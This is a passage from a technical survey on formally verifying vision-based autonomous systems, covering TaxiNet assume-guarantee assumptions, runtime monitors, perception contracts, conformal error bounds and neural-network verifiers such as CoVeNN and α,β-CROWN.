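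Two of these three estimates are wrong. They are acceptable because the controller responds to all three with a left turn, the only safe command. The published automaton gives the following limits for all seven states that the aircraft can reach:

| True state | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | All | 9 |
| Centre, pointing left | Straight, right turn | 6 |
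| Centre, pointing right | Straight, left turn | 6 |
| Left, straight | Straight, right turn | 6 |
| Right, straight | Straight, left turn | 6 |
| Left, pointing left | Right turn | 3 |
| Right, pointing right | Left turn | 3 |

This tolerance makes a large difference for TaxiNet. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured how often the network confuses each interval with the others, and modeled the distance and heading errors as independent. It follows from their figures that when the aircraft is right of the line and pointing right, both parts of the estimate are correct 31% of the time, but the estimate is acceptable 74% of the time. When the aircraft is left of the line and pointing left, both parts are also correct about 31% of the time, but the estimate is acceptable 97% of the time. This difference in acceptability comes mainly from the heading, which TaxiNet gets right for 96% of left-pointing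 images and 52% of right-pointing ones. Judged only by how often the full estimate is correct, the network would seem equally good in both states.

If M2 follows every one of these rules, it also satisfies the weakest assumption, but a network can satisfy the assumption without following every rule. For example, a broken network that always reports "centre, straight" satisfies the assumption in this model, because the aircraft starts on the centreline, always goes straight and never reaches a state in which that report is dangerous. However, the network breaks the rule for an aircraft that is right of the line and pointing right. The rules are therefore stricter than safety requires, which seems to be an advantage in this case.

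The rules are also easier to use than the assumption because testers can check them on individual labelled images instead of sequences. Zheng and colleagues call constructing precise specifications a persistent bottleneck in testing learning-enabled systems, and here an algorithm produces them. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner was using the rules to work out requirements for the network.

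### How the computation scales

The size of the network has no effect on the computation, because the network isn't in the model. What matters is how finely the model divides the outputs. Păsăreanu and colleagues kept the three heading intervals, increased the number of distance intervals, and computed assumptions that mention only the estimates. A selection of their results:

| Distance intervals | Possible estimates | States in M1 | States in the assumption | Time (seconds) |
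|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

The assumption stays small, and its size grows in proportion to the number of possible estimates. The running time grows much faster. Going from 51 to 101 intervals roughly quadruples the size of M1 and makes the computation 28 times slower. The vehicle also has only two state variables, and the model ignores its speed. Adding speed or a second vehicle would multiply the states of M1, which is ordinary state explosion. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping outputs that the controller treats alike. In the smallest model, this would reduce nine estimates to three groups, one for each command.

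### Monitoring the estimates at run time

A program that monitors the network during operation could halt the aircraft whenever an estimate violates the assumption. If the assumption refers to true states, the program needs those states to check it, but the aircraft uses a perception network because it doesn't have them. Sometimes another sensor can supply the true state. Otherwise, the algorithm can hide the true states along with the commands and compute an assumption over the estimates alone.

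Hiding the true states can only make the assumption stricter. Suppose wind sometimes pushes an aircraft off the centreline, leaving it right of the line and pointing right. After a command to go straight, the aircraft may be in that state or still on the centreline. An assumption over true states and estimates can permit every estimate when the aircraft is on the centreline, and only the three left-turn estimates when it has been pushed. An assumption over estimates alone has to be safe for both states, so it permits only the three left-turn estimates and forbids "centre, straight" even when that is correct. If the wind could also push the aircraft to the left, no estimate would be acceptable, because one possible state would require a left turn and another a right turn.

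The published taxiing model avoids this drawback because its dynamics are deterministic and its starting state is fixed. The estimates determine the commands, which determine every later state, so the monitor can track the aircraft without observing its state. The smallest assumption therefore has seven states, one for each state the aircraft can reach. These simplifications also make the example easier than real taxiing. An aircraft that behaved exactly like the model could go straight with its camera covered and never leave the centreline, whereas a real one drifts, and the monitor's record of its position would become inaccurate.

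Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, to test the monitor on a model of the whole loop that includes the measured error rates. With the monitor in place, the model never violates either safety limit. They then computed how often the monitor would have to intervene for a more accurate and a less accurate version of the network. The probability of violating the assumption tends to 1 for both as the run gets longer, but grows much more slowly for the more accurate network.

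If a network has some fixed chance of an unacceptable estimate at every step, the probability that the monitor intervenes tends to 1 as the run gets longer. With a 1% chance per step, the monitor would intervene within 100 steps with probability 63%. The error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues publish are far worse. They imply that the network triggers a needless right turn 29% of the time when the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight. After such a turn, the next estimate is unacceptable 26% of the time. If needless left turns are included, the monitor would halt about 8% of runs by the second estimate.

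In a 2023 talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu says the monitor is safe but prevents the system from operating. In the taxiing model, each intervention replaces a command that would have broken a safety limit, so the monitor prevents accidents by halting the aircraft. This works well on a taxiway, where an aircraft can stop and wait for a pilot, but would work poorly in the air. In either case, someone has to show separately that the fallback is safe.

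Some later methods try to keep the vehicle moving. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, start from a contract that lists the estimates a given network may produce in each true state. They invert it to get, for each estimate, the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the riskiest state in that set. They tested this on a simulated cruise control that used two standard vision networks. The correction preserved safety in 33 (73%) of the 45 scenarios where the original system had been unsafe. Completion times rose by only 2.8% on average in the corrected scenarios. They attribute the 12 failures to the inverted contract, which was learned from data and sometimes left out the true state.

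*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) returns to the taxiing task, with a simulated robot in place of the aircraft and some randomness in how it moves. The network outputs a set of states that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A filter then allows only the commands that are safe for every state in the set. If the set is so large that no command is allowed, the robot gets stuck. At 95%, the robot completed its run more often than one with an ordinary network and a filter that treats the network's output as the true state. At 99% and 99.5%, it left the taxiway or turned too far less often, but it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than the robot with the ordinary network. The paper leaves open how to bound the probability of an accident over a whole run when perception is imperfect.

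All these monitors need a network that outputs a position or a similar small set of quantities. Many newer robots instead act directly on learned internal representations, and *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes writing formal specifications over such representations as an open challenge.

### The premise that nobody has proved

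The algorithm guarantees the first premise of the basic rule, that M1 satisfies P under the assumption. The second premise is that the real camera and network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check of this infeasible, because it would require a proof about a large network, together with a mathematical model of the camera and of all the light and weather it might operate in. So the method has not proved that an aircraft steered by TaxiNet is safe. The measured error rates show that the modelled system is not safe, since TaxiNet regularly produces estimates that the assumption forbids.

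Adding a monitor to M2 supplies the missing premise. The camera, network and monitor together satisfy the assumption because the monitor blocks any output that would violate it. The safety proof is then complete for the model of the monitored system. The figures for how often the monitor intervenes are less certain, because they assume that the test images are representative and that conditions stay the same. Watson and colleagues relax the assumption of constant conditions by modelling bright and dark images separately.

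The first premise is also questionable because it relies on a model with three distance intervals. The model assigns the same state to an aircraft 3 metres right of the line pointing 12 degrees right and one 7.9 metres right of the line pointing 34 degrees right. In the model, a left turn saves both, which seems implausible for the second aircraft. Finer intervals reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) keeps the dynamics continuous and checks whether the controller stays safe up to a fixed time under the worst perception errors and physical disturbances that the model allows.

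### Training and testing against the requirement

Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using the rules for single images to relax the training goal. Training would accept any estimate that the rule for the true state allows, rather than only the exact state, which might free the network to do better where mistakes are dangerous. They did not try this, and Păsăreanu's talk lists assumption-guided training as future work. The closest experiments use a score for how dangerous each mistake is instead of a derived rule.

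One of them, *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022), predates the method. It first estimates the future risk that each possible perception error causes in the closed loop, then adds this risk to the usual training penalty. In a small example, a controller must keep a pendulum upright using camera images. If the pendulum leans to one side, overestimating the lean still makes the controller push it back, while reporting it as upright makes the controller do nothing. Ordinary training penalizes the two errors equally. Adding the risk term raised the average time to failure from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500. On a simulated system that detects and avoids other aircraft, the paper's full method, which also collects extra training images where errors are riskiest, lowered collision risk by up to 37%.

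*Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes an object detector inside a driving simulator. The team scored each drive for collisions, insufficient distance, needless braking and lack of progress, and trained the detector to reduce the total. They assumed that the controller breaks none of these rules when it receives the true positions of all objects, much like the check with perfect perception for the taxiing aircraft. In heavy fog, which was absent from this training for both detectors, the total violation score was 129 for the detector trained on the driving rules and 479 for one trained only to detect objects accurately.

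In clear weather, the rule-trained detector was more accurate on vehicles ahead in the same lane, at 84% against 54%, and less accurate on everything else, at 58% against 66%. A relaxed training goal should produce this pattern, with fewer errors where they affect safety and more where they don't. But Fan and colleagues, like Corso and colleagues, measured the improvement in simulation and proved no bound on the remaining errors. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) does aim for a safety proof when training a controller that acts directly on images, but it uses an image generator in place of the camera. The proof therefore doesn't cover real images that the generator fails to reproduce.

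## Estimating a perception network's error bounds from data

A weakest assumption depends only on the controller and the vehicle, so engineers can compute one and then find that their network doesn't satisfy it. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign instead run the network on images whose true state they know, measure its errors, and check whether the controller can tolerate errors of that size. They call the error bound a perception contract. An article in Nautilus, a science magazine, compares it to knowing that a speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who knows this can avoid speeding by staying 5 miles per hour below the limit.

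### Conformance and correctness

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a perception contract as a map M from each true state x to a set M(x) of allowed estimates. Write h(x, e) for the estimate that the camera and network produce in state x and environment e, where e describes conditions such as light and fog. For a chosen set of states and a chosen set of environments, M must meet two conditions:

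- Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x) for every one of these states and environments.
- Correctness: the closed loop stays safe even if the estimate at each step can be any member of M(x).

In the basic assume-guarantee rule, M would be the assumption A. Correctness is the premise about the controller and the vehicle, and conformance is the premise about the camera and the network. Together they imply, by induction over the steps of a run, that the real system is safe. If the model with M can reach the real state, conformance puts the real estimate inside M(x), so the model can also reach the next real state. Conformance has to hold on every state that the real system visits. Nobody knows those states before the proof, but showing conformance on a crude overestimate of them is enough.

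As with the 15-metre assumption in the braking example, M has to suit both premises: a larger M(x) makes conformance easier and correctness harder.

The first work on the idea was *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), in which Hsieh, Li and colleagues studied a small electric car that keeps its lane with a neural lane detector. They divided the car's possible offsets and headings into up to 160 cells, and in each cell fitted the centre of M(x) to the network's outputs by linear regression. They then computed the distance from this centre to the nearest estimate that would make the car break the requirement, and set the radius of M(x) just below that distance. This makes the closed loop safe by construction, but doesn't establish how often the network's outputs fall inside M(x).

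In several cells, more than 90% of the test outputs conformed to the required error bounds, but near the middle of the lane almost none did. Hsieh and colleagues had required that the car's tracking error never increase. A perfectly centred car has no tracking error, so nearly any wrong estimate increases it. When they required only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit, this problem disappeared. Low conformance can therefore result from a strict safety requirement as well as from a poor network. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes contracts synthesized for a lane-keeping vehicle and a farm robot that follows crop rows, and reports that the contracts generalized well to images from later runs.

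### Fitting a contract with LearnContract

Li and colleagues secure conformance first, with an algorithm called LearnContract. The user chooses a target conformance, a margin ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) random pairs of a state and an environment, and record the network's estimate for each pair.
2. Fit the centre of M(x) by ordinary regression of the estimates on the true states. If the network always places the aircraft 3 metres too far left, the centre moves 3 metres left as well, and the radius doesn't have to cover that error.
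3. Measure how far each estimate lies from its centre.
4. Fit the radius by quantile regression, which finds a function of the state that a chosen fraction of these distances stay below. The fraction is the target conformance plus ε.

The formula for n comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to lie from the true average. If a fraction p̂ of the n samples fall inside the contract, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true conformance is at least

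p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With a margin of 1% and a δ of 0.1%, n is about 34,500. To conclude that true conformance is at least 90%, the engineers need at least 91% of these samples to fall inside the contract.

Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract fixed before drawing the samples. LearnContract fits the centre and radius to the same samples it uses to measure the fraction, which can make that fraction slightly too high. The effect should be small with tens of thousands of samples and a simple regression, and measuring the fraction on a fresh batch of samples would remove it.

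### Narrowing the conditions with DaRePC

A contract from LearnContract may be too loose for the safety proof. In that case an algorithm called DaRePC narrows the conditions that the proof has to cover. It starts with the full set of starting states, the full range of environments, and one nominal environment in which the system is safe from at least one starting state. It then repeats the following steps:

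1. Compute every state that the closed loop could reach from a set of starting states if the estimates could be anywhere in the contract.
2. If these states always lie inside the required region, the proof for this set of starting states is complete.
3. If at some time they all lie outside the region, stop and return the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
4. If at some time they lie partly outside, split the starting states in two, remove environments in which the estimates are far from the truth, learn a new contract, and try again.

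Li and colleagues prove that this process ends with either a contract or a counterexample if the network conforms to the contracts, the contracts tighten to the network's exact output as the environments shrink towards the nominal one, and the system meets or violates the requirement by some margin.

They tested the second condition on 80,000 samples from a landing system. Six rounds of shrinking left 62,638 samples, and each later contract they examined lay inside the earlier ones. This nesting also matters for soundness, because DaRePC does not recheck starting states that passed in an earlier round. The proofs for those states still hold if the new contract allows only estimates that the old one allowed.

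### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

AutoLand is an automated landing system that Li and colleagues built with industry partners. A neural network finds key points on the runway in a camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position, pitch and yaw. The aircraft begins its approach 2.3 kilometres from touchdown at a height of 120 metres, and must stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes on the way down. The environment has two variables, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

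DroneRace is a quadrotor that flies through a series of gates in fog and changing light. It estimates its position with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses and discards those that don't match the camera image. In both cases the perception code is real, but the vehicle and the images are simulated.

| | AutoLand | DroneRace |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
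| Samples | About 40,000 | At least 5,756 |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance in simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs in the conditions that DaRePC kept | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in the conditions that it removed | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The last two rows show that DaRePC separates good conditions from bad ones well. For AutoLand, a designer would have struggled to guess the boundary between them. The system is mostly unreliable in dim light, but a sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians from the runway direction compensates for the dimness. In nearly normal light, a sun at the same angle causes glare that hides the key points.

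DaRePC also found a counterexample when the aircraft could start at any height between 100 and 140 metres, instead of between 118 and 122. All 30 simulations from the states and environments it returned violated the requirement. The simulations were needed because a counterexample, like a proof, is certain only if the network conforms fully.

DroneRace fits the theory less well because its particle filter also uses past images, while the definition of a contract treats the estimate as a function of the current state and environment. Li and colleagues therefore drew their samples along the drone's planned path, which ties the contract to that path. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the landing system, adds images from Google Earth to the rendered ones and uses contracts that prove stability.

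### What conformance per step is worth

The safety theorem requires the network to conform at every step of a landing, whereas 92.4% is an average over single estimates. Suppose the chance of a violation is 7.6% at each step. By the union bound, the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of these chances. The sum first exceeds 100% at 14 steps, beyond which the bound is uninformative, and an AutoLand simulation has about 1,000 steps. For DroneRace, the sum exceeds 100% after 4 steps.

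The network did better in the AutoLand test runs than on the samples. Out of about 30,000 estimates, 410 fell outside the contract, an average of about 14 per run. Even at this lower rate, the union bound is uninformative after 74 steps. If the violations were independent, only about one run in a million would have none. But they probably come in clusters, because the light stays the same throughout a run and nearby positions produce similar images, and clustering would leave more runs without any.

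All 30 landings were safe, and only one left the set of states that the proof had computed. The theorem guarantees safety only for runs in which every estimate stays within the error bounds, so it doesn't explain why runs with violations were safe. A run can be safe despite a violation because the proof assumes the worst allowed estimate at every step, whereas real errors partly cancel out and the controller can correct for one bad estimate at the next step. This is probably why the landings were safe, but nobody has proved how much margin it provides. The landings are also only modest evidence of safety, since even if 10% of landings in these conditions were unsafe, 30 in a row would be safe about 4% of the time.

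To cover 95% of 1,000-step landings with a union bound, the network would need a conformance of 99.995% at each step. Hoeffding's inequality would then require about 1.4 billion samples for a δ of 0.1%, even if every sample conformed. An exact calculation for the case with no violations requires only about 138,000. The bigger obstacle is that a contract loose enough to reach 99.995% conformance might allow errors that the controller can't tolerate. For DroneRace, Li and colleagues had already lowered the target to 70% because the perception system was so sensitive.

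The samples would also have to resemble the states the vehicle visits at each step. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating a conformance figure as the probability that the system is safe, because the sampling distribution may differ from the distribution in operation.

### Bounding the error over a whole run

Treating a whole run as one sample avoids the union bound over steps. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) records the largest perception error in each of N runs. If a new run comes from the same process, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 runs. That error is therefore no larger than the k-th smallest recorded error with probability at least 1 − α, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This method, called conformal prediction, works however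 strongly the errors within a run depend on one another.

For example, with 30 runs and a target of 95%, the rank is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, so the bound is the largest error in any of the 30 runs. The AutoLand test runs would have been enough to calculate such a bound, although it might have been too large for the safety proof. The 95% is also an average over the different sets of 30 runs the engineers might have recorded.

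A single error bound for all states is often looser than necessary, because perception is much worse in some states than in others. Geng and colleagues divide the states into regions, calculate a bound for each region, and split the total failure probability α among the regions. They then compute the states that the system can reach if its perception errors stay within these bounds.

They tested this on a simulated car that must rock its way out of a valley and reads its position from blurred images. With seven regions, the total width of the reachable sets over 90 steps was 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method whose bounds vary with time, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. The errors stayed within the bounds throughout in 95.2% of 2,000 test runs. On a one-tenth-scale racing car, the proven distance from the wall increased only slightly, from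 about 20 centimetres to about 21.

Geng and colleagues recorded their runs with the same controller they verified. If engineers use an error bound to design a new controller, the vehicle may visit different states and the guarantee no longer holds. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses this problem.

### From an estimate back to the possible states

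A vehicle in operation doesn't know its true state, so it can't look up M(x). It needs an inverse contract like the one that Miao and colleagues used for cruise control. In symbols, the set of possible states for an estimate y is

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}.

Suppose a speedometer reads up to 10 miles per hour too low. At a true speed of 60, it shows between 50 and 60. So when it shows 60, the true speed is between 60 and 70. The range from 60 to 70 is the inverse set for that reading. As long as perception conforms to the contract, the true state is in the inverse set.

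*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) trains a small neural network to bound the perception error of a real quadcopter landing on a pad. The main source of error was that the camera was not synchronized with the system tracking the quadcopter's position. The network takes the quadcopter's state and the estimated position of the pad, and outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. Training penalizes ellipsoids that miss the pad or are large. The quadcopter lands only if the ellipsoid fits inside a target box of 10 by 10 by 5 centimetres. Otherwise it flies closer and measures again. It landed safely in all 10 trials, while a version that used every estimate without this check succeeded in one.

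The ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19% of new measurements. An error rate per measurement is more useful here than for AutoLand, because a safe landing depends mainly on the one measurement that the quadcopter finally relies on. But the rate applies only to the original camera settings. When Sun and colleagues increased the camera's buffer from one image to five, which delayed the images, the error rate rose to 11.05%. They also prove an upper bound on the error rate, but one of its terms grows with the square root of the ratio of network parameters to samples. With roughly 11,000 parameters and 5,000 samples, this term alone probably exceeds 100%, so the evidence for the low error rate comes from the test flights.

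Miao and colleagues learned the inverse contract for their cruise control from 5,000 pairs of states and estimates, collected in three hours of simulated driving. Their model is a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so repeated runs on one estimate produce a set of possible states. They tested it in 54 scenarios that combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real perception networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. Completion time increased by 2.8% relative to driving with perfect perception.

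Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to the learned set leaving out the true state, in which case their safety theorem no longer applies. This may not be the whole explanation, because the set left out the true state 8.8% of the time on new data, so it probably did so in many of the 33 successful scenarios too.

The failures also depended on the controller. On the same roads and in the same weather, nine occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third. The controllers differ only in how they steer. The theorem assumes that a command that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in every less risky one. This is plausible for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough for an obstacle 10 metres away also brakes hard enough for one 20 metres away. It can fail for steering when the car might be at either edge of its lane, because a hard left turn that keeps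 it in its lane at the right edge would take it out of the lane at the left edge.

Engineers can also use an error bound when they design the controller. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a vehicle's path and designs its controller together, using a bound that varies with the state, so the path can go through places where perception is accurate. In a small-scale driving task with a laser scanner, the vehicle was safe in 100% of runs, compared with a reported 93% for an earlier method. The safety guarantee assumes the error bound is valid.

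## Proving that a neural network meets its contract

Sampling can show that a network usually stays within its error bounds, but it always leaves some probability of a violation. A neural network verifier tries to rule out violations for a whole set of inputs. Given a network, a set of inputs X and a set of outputs Y, it decides whether every input in X produces an output in Y.

### What a verifier decides

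The verifier looks for a counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output is outside Y. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time or memory.

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden layers and one output:

a = max(0, x),  b = max(0, −x);  h = max(0, a + b);  y = 3 − 2h.

The verifier must prove that y is always positive. The quickest method is to track the range of each value. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so h is at most 2 and y is at least −1, which is too loose a bound to prove the property. But a and b are never positive at the same time. If the verifier treats x ≥ 0 and x < 0 as separate cases, either a or b is 0 in each case, so h is at most 1 and y is at least 1.

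This splitting is called branch-and-bound. In the worst case, every neuron that may or may not be active doubles the number of cases. α,β-CROWN reduces the number of splits by tracking linear bounds instead of plain ranges. It won the 2026 competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It runs these calculations on a graphics processor (GPU), and the competition's GPUs had 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory.

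Memory often limits what can be proved. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), Duong, Shriver and colleagues tested two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, on image classifiers of increasing depth. The classifiers were built from residual blocks of three convolutional layers each. With up to nine blocks, both verifiers finished every run, though they could not always settle the property. With twelve blocks, both ran out of GPU memory, which was 24 gigabytes, on all ten test problems. Switching to a CPU, which has more memory available, didn't help, because either a single pass through the network took over 30 minutes or the operating system stopped the program.

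The other obstacle is defining the set X. Cai, Fan and Bak, in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (2025), give the example of requiring a network to recognize every image of a car 5 metres ahead. Nobody has a formula for that set, since it depends on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. Most published proofs about image networks therefore cover only images close to one reference image, as in the emergency-braking proposal.

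Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its calculations, so even a finished proof has a small gap. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples so close to the boundary that rounding determines whether they count.

### Cutting a network into pieces

CoVeNN, a tool by Duong and colleagues, saves memory by verifying a network one piece at a time. It applies the basic assume-guarantee rule to layers, so the first piece must map X into some set γ, and the second must map γ into Y. The argument can't become circular because information in these networks only flows forward.

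The difficulty is finding γ. CoVeNN uses a box, which gives each neuron at the cut a lower and an upper bound, and proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses where to cut, preferring places where few values pass from one piece to the next, and pieces as large as the underlying verifier can handle.
2. It computes a rough box at each cut, working forward from X, and checks whether the last box is enough to prove the property.
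3. If it isn't, CoVeNN searches for the most extreme values that each piece actually produces. These give a smaller box that is probably too small.
4. It guesses bounds between the two boxes for the neurons with the widest ranges, and asks the verifier to prove them.
5. Where the verifier can't prove a guessed bound, CoVeNN keeps the weaker bound that the verifier did prove.
6. It checks the last piece again with the tighter box, and repeats the process for up to four rounds.

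Suppose CoVeNN cuts the small network after h and gets its rough box by tracking ranges. The box allows h to reach 2, so CoVeNN can't show that the second piece gives a positive y, although the property is true. Trying different values of x never produces an h above 1. CoVeNN might then guess a bound a third of the way from 1 to 2, which is 4/3. The verifier can prove this bound by splitting on the sign of x, which guarantees that y is at least 1/3. If it had proved only h ≤ 1.4, y would still be at least 0.2.

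The choice of cut matters too. If the cut came after a and b, no box would work. Each can reach 1, and a box can't express the fact that one of them is always 0, so even the tightest box contains the point a = b = 1, where y is −1.

Every box CoVeNN relies on has a proof, so CoVeNN's conclusions are as sound as the underlying verifier. But it returns only "proved" or "unknown" and doesn't search for counterexamples to the property.

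Duong and colleagues tested it on seven networks with 20 properties each and allowed an hour per property. Four were image classifiers (ResNets) and three were autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image and reconstruct it. The properties require that small changes to an image leave its label unchanged or its reconstruction close to the original.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone |
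|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 20 | 43,000 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 18 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Properties proved, out of 140 | | | 95 | 59 | 14 | 11 |

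Without refinement, CoVeNN with NeuralSAT proved 45 properties. With refinement, it proved another 41 on the autoencoders and nine on the 18-block classifier, but no more on the other three classifiers. For those three, either the rough box was already good enough or four rounds of tightening didn't make the proof succeed. No tool proved or disproved the remaining 42 properties.

These results are much better than those of Cobleigh and colleagues, who found that decomposition rarely helped with conventional software. One reason is that the whole-network verifiers here mostly ran out of memory, so CoVeNN could beat them just by finishing. Its largest network has 706,000 parameters, far fewer than many perception networks in use. Each property concerns small changes to one image, so none could serve as the 15-metre assumption about a red light.

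### Verifying only the last layers

An earlier method avoids both the large early layers and the need to describe images. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied an Audi network that takes a camera image and outputs the next point and direction for a car to follow. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far to the left".

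A small trained classifier expresses the condition "the road bends right" using the values in one of the network's last layers. The verifier searches for values in that layer for which the classifier detects a right bend and the rest of the network outputs a command to steer far left, so it doesn't have to analyse the earlier layers.

If the verifier considered every possible combination of values, it would find counterexamples that no real image produces. So Cheng and colleagues recorded the values produced by the training images and assumed that values in operation would stay within the same limits. A monitor raises a warning if a value goes outside these limits while the car is driving. Unlike CoVeNN, which proves its box from the input set, this method takes its limits from data and relies on the monitor to detect violations.

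Upper and lower limits for each neuron were often too coarse. If two neurons always rise and fall together, these limits still allow one to be high while the other is low. Cheng and colleagues therefore sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons, which rules out such combinations.

With these limits, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on one, and suspected that the network was at fault. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the small classifier did little better than chance. The last layers of a network tend to discard information that its output doesn't need.

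The proof also depends on the classifier recognizing right bends. If 2% of images in operation show a right bend that the classifier misses, the guarantee covers only the other 98%. The monitor doesn't catch these misses, because the values in the layer can be ordinary.

### Putting a generator in place of the camera

A generative network can supply the missing description of the images. In 2022, Katz, Corso and colleagues trained one to produce the camera image from a taxiing aircraft's position and heading, plus a few extra numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. This approach, called surrogate verification, replaces "every image of a car 5 metres ahead" with "every image that the generator can produce when the distance is 5 metres", which is a precise set.

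Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network that takes a state and returns a command. Its input has a few dimensions instead of thousands of pixels, but the verifier still has to analyze every layer.

The original method divides the possible states into a grid of cells. For each cell, it computes the range of possible commands, combines this with the range of states to bound the next state, and marks every cell that the result touches. Cai and colleagues identify two ways in which this overestimates where the vehicle can go:

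- The range of commands doesn't record which state led to which command. If the left half of a cell leads to a right turn and the right half to a left turn, the method also allows the opposite pairs. Cai and colleagues fix this with composition, which analyses the generator, controller and dynamics together.
- Marking whole cells adds states that the vehicle can't reach, and the next step starts from all of them. Unrolling reduces this error by joining two or three time steps into one larger network and marking cells only at the end.

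In the taxiing task, the aircraft started anywhere within 10 metres of the centreline, heading within 10 degrees of its direction. All the methods proved that the aircraft settles near the centreline. The final region contained 661 cells with the original method, 383 with composition, and 240 with composition and two-step unrolling.

The improvement matters more on a braking task, where a car must stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. The grid has 10,000 cells, each a combination of distance and speed, and simulations found collisions from 3,463 of them. Composition alone proved no cells safe. Unrolling two steps proved 384 safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669, which left 3,868 undecided.

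It is easiest to see why the one-step method fails with a car that is almost 60 metres from the obstacle and barely moving. At 0.3 metres per second, the car travels at most 1.5 centimetres in one step of 0.05 seconds, while a cell is 60 centimetres long. But if the car is at the edge of its cell nearest the obstacle, it can cross into the next cell. The method then treats every position in that cell as reachable, including the edge nearest the obstacle, and repeats this error at later steps until the reachable positions include the obstacle.

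Making the controller react less often reduces this error, because the car moves further between steps. At five commands per second instead of twenty, the controller was much easier to verify, and only 3.5% of cells remained undecided. It was slightly worse in simulation, with 4.4% more unsafe cells. Unrolling beyond three steps was impractical because the combined network became too large. Akinwande and colleagues later left no state undecided in their work on braking, so this was not a fundamental limit.

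Larger and more detailed images need larger generators, which are again hard to verify. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the image into meaningful parts, such as a vehicle and its background, with a smaller generator for each. Engineers would verify the generators separately and combine the results.

They tested the idea on two simple simulated tasks, using three generators for each:

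| Task | Parameters, single generator | Parameters, three generators | Mean squared error, single | Mean squared error, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 200,259 | 144,665 | 0.029 | 0.052 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 360,773 | 78,101 | 0.188 | 0.306 |

The landing task had the larger saving, but its images also became noticeably worse. Their similarity to the originals fell from 0.87 to 0.63 on a standard measure where 1 is a perfect match. The experiment measured size and image quality but did not include verification.

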